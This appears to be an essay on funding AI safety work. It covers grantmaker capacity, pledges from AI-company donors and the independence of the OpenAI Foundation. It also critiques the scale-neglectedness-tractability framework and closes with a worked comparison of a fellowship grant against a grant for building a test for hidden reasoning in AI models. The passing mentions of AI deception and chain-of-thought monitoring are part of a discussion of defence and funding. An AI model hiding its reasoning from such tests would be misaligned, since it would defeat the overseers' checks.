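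Grantmakers can spend more with the same staff by making larger grants. Of all the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for global catastrophic risks, it made more than half in 2026. A $20 million grant doesn't take a hundred times as much work as a $200,000 one, so busy grantmakers will tend to neglect small projects. This would explain why grantmaking.ai's round left 58 endorsed projects unfunded in a field with over a billion dollars.

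Delaying a grant reduces the good it does if the field's funding is growing. Suppose $30 million goes unspent for a year and the field's funding doubles in that time. Under logarithmic returns, and ignoring interest, the $30 million will do half as much good as it would have done now. A grantmaker who could have spent it well this year would have been worth as much as $15 million in grants.

Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles in mid-October 2026, a month after it had described itself as hiring aggressively. It may have been between hiring rounds. Muehlhauser had also explained that Coefficient Giving could take on only so many beginners before it needed more experienced managers, who are harder to find. Offering more money to the same advisers won't fix that shortage soon, but a new donor who brings competent staff adds capacity as well as money.

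New funders sometimes hire their staff from existing ones. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to run its work on disease. In July it also hired Michael Belinsky, who had led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences. By November, Schmidt Sciences had named no successor and announced no winners from its three AI safety calls of 2026, although decisions on two of them were due in the summer. The delay may have other causes, but a new funder can displace grantmakers as well as grants.

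### What the new donors have promised and paid

Employees and founders of AI companies could soon give far more than the field now receives. KSL cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive an extra $1.85 billion a year, as much as the highest projection of total funding from all sources in 2026. That would double the field's funding and, under logarithmic returns, halve the value of a marginal dollar.

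Very little of this money has arrived. Anthropic has 5,300 employees and matches their share donations, but many of them are not yet allowed to sell or donate their shares. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025), OpenAI reopened share donations in November 2025 for the first time since 2022 and gave employees only a short window to decide.

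These donors could also give to many other causes. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow, and animal welfare groups are getting to know the donors' advisers. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. He thinks, though, that AI's dangers and promise should make this group act faster.

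The OpenAI Foundation is further along, and the gap between what it has promised and what it has paid is easier to see. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing for 2025. Almost all of the $167 billion was shares in OpenAI or rights to them. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. Spending 1% of the $167 billion on AI safety each year would roughly match all the philanthropic money expected for the field in 2026.

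WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the foundation committed in March 2026 to grant $1 billion over the following year, on top of an earlier $25 billion pledge with no deadline. By late September it had approved over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million. The foundation counts approved agreements towards its goal, so it can meet the goal before paying out most of the money.

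Most of the OpenAI Foundation's money isn't for AI safety. The foundation also pays for disease research and work on AI's economic effects. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local non-profits working in community services, the arts and journalism. The $130 million or more planned for "AI resilience" is about an eighth of a $1 billion programme, and it covers biological threats, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI as well as model safety. Anyone who gives less now because OpenAI's billions are coming would be relying on only part of that eighth.

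### Can the new donors be independent?

The OpenAI Foundation's board controls OpenAI, WTOP reports, and one of the company's co-founders runs the foundation's AI resilience programme. A group that took the foundation's money and then investigated an OpenAI model would depend on a funder that controls the company it was investigating. Even if the foundation never interfered, the group might choose topics less likely to upset it, and outsiders might not believe a finding favourable to OpenAI.

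How much this matters depends on the work. If a researcher publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models, anyone with the right equipment can test it, whoever paid for it, but people have to take advice about regulation partly on trust. OpenAI Foundation money could therefore replace independent money fairly well in technical research but poorly in policy or company oversight. Donors without a stake in AI companies would do more good by moving towards policy and oversight as the foundation grows, because d would stay low there.

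Coefficient Giving faces a milder version of the problem, because it now invests in some for-profit AI companies as well as making grants. The shares it gives away go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so the companies' success could pay for bed nets. The foundation says Coefficient Giving expects its AI investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

Having more independent funders also makes it more likely that at least one backs a harmful project. If five funders decide separately, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving such a project, the chance that at least one approves it is 41%. This risk is serious in AI policy, where a clumsy campaign can turn politicians against the whole field.

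Funders can reduce the danger by discussing grants with each other before they decide. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers set up a panel of nine outside organisations that could comment on 30 to 35 disputed grants but not block them. Such discussions would also stop two funders from paying for the same thing. But funders who talk constantly may come to share the same blind spots, which would remove one of the main reasons for having several funders.

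### Attention that replaces money and attention that makes it worth more

New interest in a problem makes it less neglected only if it brings resources, though people often treat any new interest as a sign of less neglect. In the formula k/R, those resources increase R, but new interest may also increase k. If AI companies start paying for research that a donor was about to fund, the donor should fund something else. But research that donors have already paid for does more good if the companies become more willing to use it.

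Suppose a field's funding doubles because AI has become a political issue. On its own, this halves the value of the next dollar. But suppose public pressure also leads developers to adopt 80% of the useful research, up from 40%. If everything else is the same, k doubles too, and the next dollar does as much good as before. If adoption rose only to 60%, the next dollar would do three quarters as much good as before.

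Attention from researchers can have a similar effect, since organisations can hire more people with the same money when more researchers want to work on safety. The gain is small if those organisations have no room for new staff.

In policy, attention can increase both k and R. A proposal for testing AI models was worth little when no legislator would read it. After the attack on Hugging Face, officials have more reason to read such proposals, but donors also have more reason to fund more of them. The tenth proposal on the same subject will add little to the first nine. Attention can also attract organised opponents, as it did in California in 2024, and a donor may then have to spend more to achieve what a smaller grant could have achieved earlier.

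## When should a funder estimate cost-effectiveness directly?

A funder should estimate cost-effectiveness directly once it has a specific grant to assess and knows enough to guess what the money would change. Scale, neglectedness and tractability describe a problem rather than a particular attempt to solve it, so two AI safety grants get the same three scores even if one pays for a useful experiment and the other for an unnecessary conference.

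### Halstead and Dickens on the framework's limits

John Halstead, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, argued that the usual definitions make part of the framework redundant. If tractability means how much of a problem a given sum of money would solve, it already accounts for neglectedness, among other factors, so a funder only needs to multiply it by scale. The 80,000 Hours version avoids this overlap. But the framework was meant to help people who can't say what an extra million dollars would achieve, and a funder who can fill in all of that version's three ratios must already be able to say this.

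Halstead proposes dropping the total score. A funder would first rank problems by the ratio of scale to current resources, then consider whether the problems differ enough in other ways that affect progress to overturn the ranking. These include political opposition, commercial incentives and how many parties would have to cooperate. This produces only a rough order, which Halstead thinks is all that such broad information can support. For decisions that move tens of millions of dollars, he wanted funders to examine the work itself, for example by asking whether technical AI safety research can make progress at all.

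One of his examples of a direct estimate, made without assessing neglectedness, comes from the economist Lant Pritchett. An anti-poverty programme tested in several countries returned about $1,720 for every $1,000 spent. Pritchett put the cost of all the world's economists over 50 years at $300 billion, and the gain from China's change of economic strategy at $14 trillion. If economists made that change only four percentage points more likely, they would have returned about $1,870 for every $1,000 spent.

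The 4% is a guess, though, and one reader doubted that China's leaders had needed economists to see that Western countries were rich. The result is also an average over 50 years and about 40,000 economists. A donor wants to know what one more economist would add, and that probably depends on how many there already are, so neglectedness still matters.

Michael Dickens thought the three factors were useful for a first look at a cause, but that a donor who can estimate an intervention's marginal effect should do that instead. He argued that donors usually choose between specific interventions, such as handing out deworming pills or lobbying for an immigration bill, and rarely between whole causes. To make an estimate, he starts with what the intervention has achieved so far, considers why the next dollar might do more or less, and adjusts for the strength of the evidence. He had used a looser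 version of this method before giving to Raising for Effective Giving, whose past results he could measure by how much money it had moved to other charities.

This is harder in AI safety, because no grantee has a record of preventing catastrophes.

Like a detailed model, the three-factor formula is a product of guesses, and overestimating tractability tenfold makes the answer ten times too high. Defenders of broad scores say they are more robust than detailed models, such as the Center for AI Safety's model of student programmes, in which a long chain of guesses can go wrong at any step. The formula's robustness comes mostly from averaging over many possible grants, and a funder could get much of the same benefit by estimating several typical grants directly.

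Broad scores have a clearer advantage in long-term planning. A foundation that hires specialists commits itself to a field for years, and today's best grant may no longer be available when those specialists are ready. The foundation therefore needs to know whether the field will keep producing good opportunities.

One reader of Halstead's essay also found it easier to guess how much of AI safety a 10% increase in resources would solve than how much $1,000 would solve. Another reader replied that both guesses depend on what it would cost to solve AI safety. That is true, but people may still think more clearly about large changes than tiny ones.

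### Where the scores go wrong

Defining a problem narrowly can make it look a hundred times better to fund without changing what a gift would do. Suppose a million people live in extreme poverty, and donors spend $100 million a year giving $1,000 each to 100,000 of them. One village of 1,000 people receives $1,000, enough for one person. The village has a thousandth of the scale but gets a hundred-thousandth of the money, so its ratio of scale to resources is 100 times as high. But an extra $1,000 would help one person whether it went to the village or to someone elsewhere.

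Doubling the money would help another 10% of the million people but only another 0.1% of the villagers. This difference in tractability exactly cancels the village's advantage, but a scorer who gave both problems the same tractability would miss it. Halstead accepted that his ratio works only if people somewhat restrict which problems they compare.

Widening a problem can inflate its score too, if the scorer relies on Kwa's argument that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100. Suppose someone adds the fair division of other galaxies to the goals of AI safety, and this raises the problem's scale a thousandfold. Almost nobody works on that, so neglectedness hardly changes. Even if the scorer cuts tractability by the full factor of 100, the combined problem scores ten times as high, although the money would go to the same research.

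Logarithmic scores can also understate a problem's scale when the scorer averages them across uncertain outcomes. St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, gives the example of a 90% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 1 billion. On the 80,000 Hours table, saving 1 million QALYs a year scores 8 and saving 1 billion scores 14, so the average score is 8.6. But the average number of QALYs is about 101 million, which scores 12, so averaging the scores understates the scale by a factor of about 50. (St Jules puts the gap at about two points, but it is 3.4 on this table.) This mistake would particularly hurt AI safety, where much of the expected value comes from unlikely outcomes. The scorer can avoid it by averaging the quantities before taking the logarithm.

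Averaging each factor before multiplying gives the wrong answer if the factors are correlated. Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and doubling the effort would remove a tenth of that risk. If it is hard, the risk is 20%, and doubling the effort would remove a hundredth of it. Either way, doubling the effort removes 0.2 percentage points of risk. But a scorer who averages each factor separately gets a risk of 11% and a tractability of 5.5%. Their product is about 0.6 percentage points, about three times the correct figure.

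If scale and tractability rise together, the scorer makes the opposite error and gets a figure that is too low. St Jules shows that errors of this kind have no general upper limit, and suggests that how powerful AI becomes probably affects both. A direct estimate avoids the error if it calculates the result for each case before averaging. St Jules thought that organisations mostly avoid mistakes with logarithms and expected values, and worried more about individuals who score causes themselves.

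Scorers can also count a problem's neglect three times, once under each criterion. A neglected problem may remain large because nobody is working on it, and it may look tractable because nobody has tried the best approaches. One remedy is to ask how large and how tractable every problem in the comparison would be if nobody worked on it.

Total spending on a problem can hide an approach that hardly anyone funds. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives the example of nuclear war. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go toward preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small part of that money pays for research on producing food without sunlight. This research could save a great many people in a nuclear winter, and a funder who scored only the whole problem might never look at it.

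Funders can easily misjudge which approaches are neglected. The same essay describes rainforest protection as a neglected part of climate work, but a commenter replied that natural solutions are among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy. Another reader, who works in biotechnology, warned that a neglected approach to a crowded problem is more likely to be neglected for a good reason. A company that makes sensors from an unusual molecule may have almost no direct rivals, but it still competes with everyone who sells tests for the same things.

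### Grants that might do harm

A funder can estimate what share of a problem a grant would solve without asking whether it could make the problem worse. St Jules points out that negative numbers have no logarithm, so work that does net harm can't get a score on a logarithmic scale. This wouldn't matter much if scorers noticed, because nobody should fund work they expect to do net harm. But they may not think to check for harm if every cause on the list has a positive score.

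The most disputed case is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy instead proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) bases the case for the grant more on this partnership than on what the money would buy. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than organisations that only tried to reduce AI risk.

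This prediction looks accurate now, since OpenAI has become one of the leading AI developers. But an influential company can do more harm as well as more good. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, the company must have been getting something else, and that this was a safety funder's endorsement.

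Other critics thought the money had sped up AI development. A defender who had discussed the grant with Karnofsky answered that OpenAI would have existed anyway, and that without the grant it would most likely have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit company sooner. A critic replied that this kind of research is unpredictable, so the $30 million might have paid for the extra experiments that made OpenAI attractive to Microsoft, which later invested $1 billion. The defender noted that OpenAI's original backers had promised up to $1 billion, which it could in theory have drawn on.

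The benefits are no easier to establish. The same defender said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but the defender wasn't sure how much anyone could legally disclose.

Suppose the board seat had a 10% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, while the money and endorsement had a 20% chance of raising it by 0.02 points. On average the grant would lower the risk by 0.006 points. If the possible harm were three times as large, the grant would raise the risk by 0.002 points, but AI safety's score as a cause would be the same.

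Open Philanthropy planned to base renewal on whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing the risk, or the partnership was helping it become one. These were sensible criteria, but Open Philanthropy was badly placed to judge them impartially. It disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

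Fellowships that train safety researchers raise a similar dispute. Critics fear that some graduates will go on to make AI more powerful, because the fellowships teach skills that AI companies want and introduce fellows to those companies. Defenders answer that most fellows stay in safety, that the companies would otherwise have hired somebody else, and that a researcher who worries about safety may make a company more careful.

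In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, about 56 respondents were doing safety research for every one working on AI capabilities. If these answers were typical, and the programme had caused all of these careers, a capabilities researcher would have to do about 56 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good for the harm to cancel out the good. But more than half of the alumni didn't reply. If 10% of all alumni worked on capabilities and 50% on safety, five times as much harm would cancel out the good.

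One extra researcher is a bigger addition to the safety field than to the much larger capabilities industry, which they would probably do little to speed up. This favours the defenders of safety fellowships, at least for a typical fellow. But rare cases could matter more than the average. Amodei went from advising Open Philanthropy to running Anthropic. He didn't come from a safety fellowship, but a programme that produced one person like him would have to be judged mostly on whether that person's company made AI safer.

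### Counting the work that AI systems will do

Current budgets are a poor measure of neglect if AI systems will soon do much of the research. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour* proposes counting all the effort that a problem would otherwise receive, including future work by AI. For example, few people study infinite ethics, which concerns how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of value, but a philosopher who works on it now may add little if AI systems will work on it later.

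The proposal favours problems that people can't leave for later, and gives four possible reasons why they can't:

- The work has a deadline. Safety tests on a new model, for example, have to finish before its launch.
- People need the result before they can use AI labour safely. This may be true of monitoring a model's chain of thought.
- AI systems may be bad at the work, or people may not trust them to do it. Broad strategy is a possible example.
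- Nobody may assign AI systems to the work, because it is obscure or taboo, or because it conflicts with AI developers' interests.

*Which questions can't we punt?* applies the same idea to research on advanced AI. It recommends concentrating on what humans need to understand in the next few years and leaving out everything that can wait.

The adjustment could be very large. In three years, 600 technical safety researchers would do 1,800 years of work. If AI systems did another 180,000 years' worth in time to help, an extra year of human work would keep only about 1% of its value under logarithmic returns. But if there is only a 50% chance of this, and AI otherwise contributes nothing, perhaps because the company with the best systems doesn't use them for safety, the extra year would keep about half its value. A funder therefore has to be very confident that AI will do the work before dismissing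 a problem on these grounds.

AI systems also have to be trustworthy enough to do the work. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* considers a plan to use human-level AI to settle philosophical questions before anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The plan needs AI that is already aligned well enough, so it doesn't protect against misaligned AI. It also requires a pause in AI development at some point, so the most useful work today would be preparing for that pause.

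*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that we should prepare for a range of challenges beyond alignment, and against the view that AI will solve all the others if alignment succeeds. Some of these challenges may need action before capable and trustworthy AI arrives.

A funder today who takes AI labour into account has more reason to support monitoring, tests before release and policy work with a short window than theory that can wait. Training beginners is worth less if AI systems will be able to do the same research by the time the beginners are ready. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that fixing familiar failures is also work to leave to AI.

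### Two grants with the same score

A hypothetical funder is considering two grants of $1 million each. One would pay for 24 more places on a fellowship like MATS. The other would pay a small team to build a test for hidden reasoning in AI models. A developer has agreed to run the test before its next release.

Two AI safety grants have the same cause score. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 4%, the field receives $1.5 billion a year, and doubling that would remove 1% of the risk. The total score on the 80,000 Hours table is then about 23, and $1 million to either grant would save, in expectation, about 2,100 of the 8 billion people now alive.

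The table estimates each grant directly. All the probabilities and numbers of lives are guesses.

| | Fellowship | Test for hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the grant adds | 6 researchers who would not have entered the field | 80% chance of a test that nobody else would have funded |
| Chance of success | 5% for each researcher | 50% |
| Chance that the work comes before AI could do it | 50% | 100% |
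| Lives saved by a success | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Expected benefit | 1,200 lives | 3,200 lives |
| Expected harm | 800 lives, from one fellow who moves into capabilities research | 320 lives, from a 10% chance that the test wrongly reassures the developer and costs 4,000 lives |
| Net value | 400 lives | 2,880 lives |

By this estimate, the test does about seven times as much good as the fellowship. But if 12 of the fellows would not otherwise have entered the field, and AI couldn't take over their work, the fellowship would save 4,000 lives and do more good than the test.

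The value of the test grant depends heavily on whether someone else would pay for the test. If the developer would probably fund it, and the grant has only a 10% chance of making the difference, the grant's value falls to 360 lives, slightly less than the fellowship's. The funder should ask the developer whether it would pay for the test before approving the grant.
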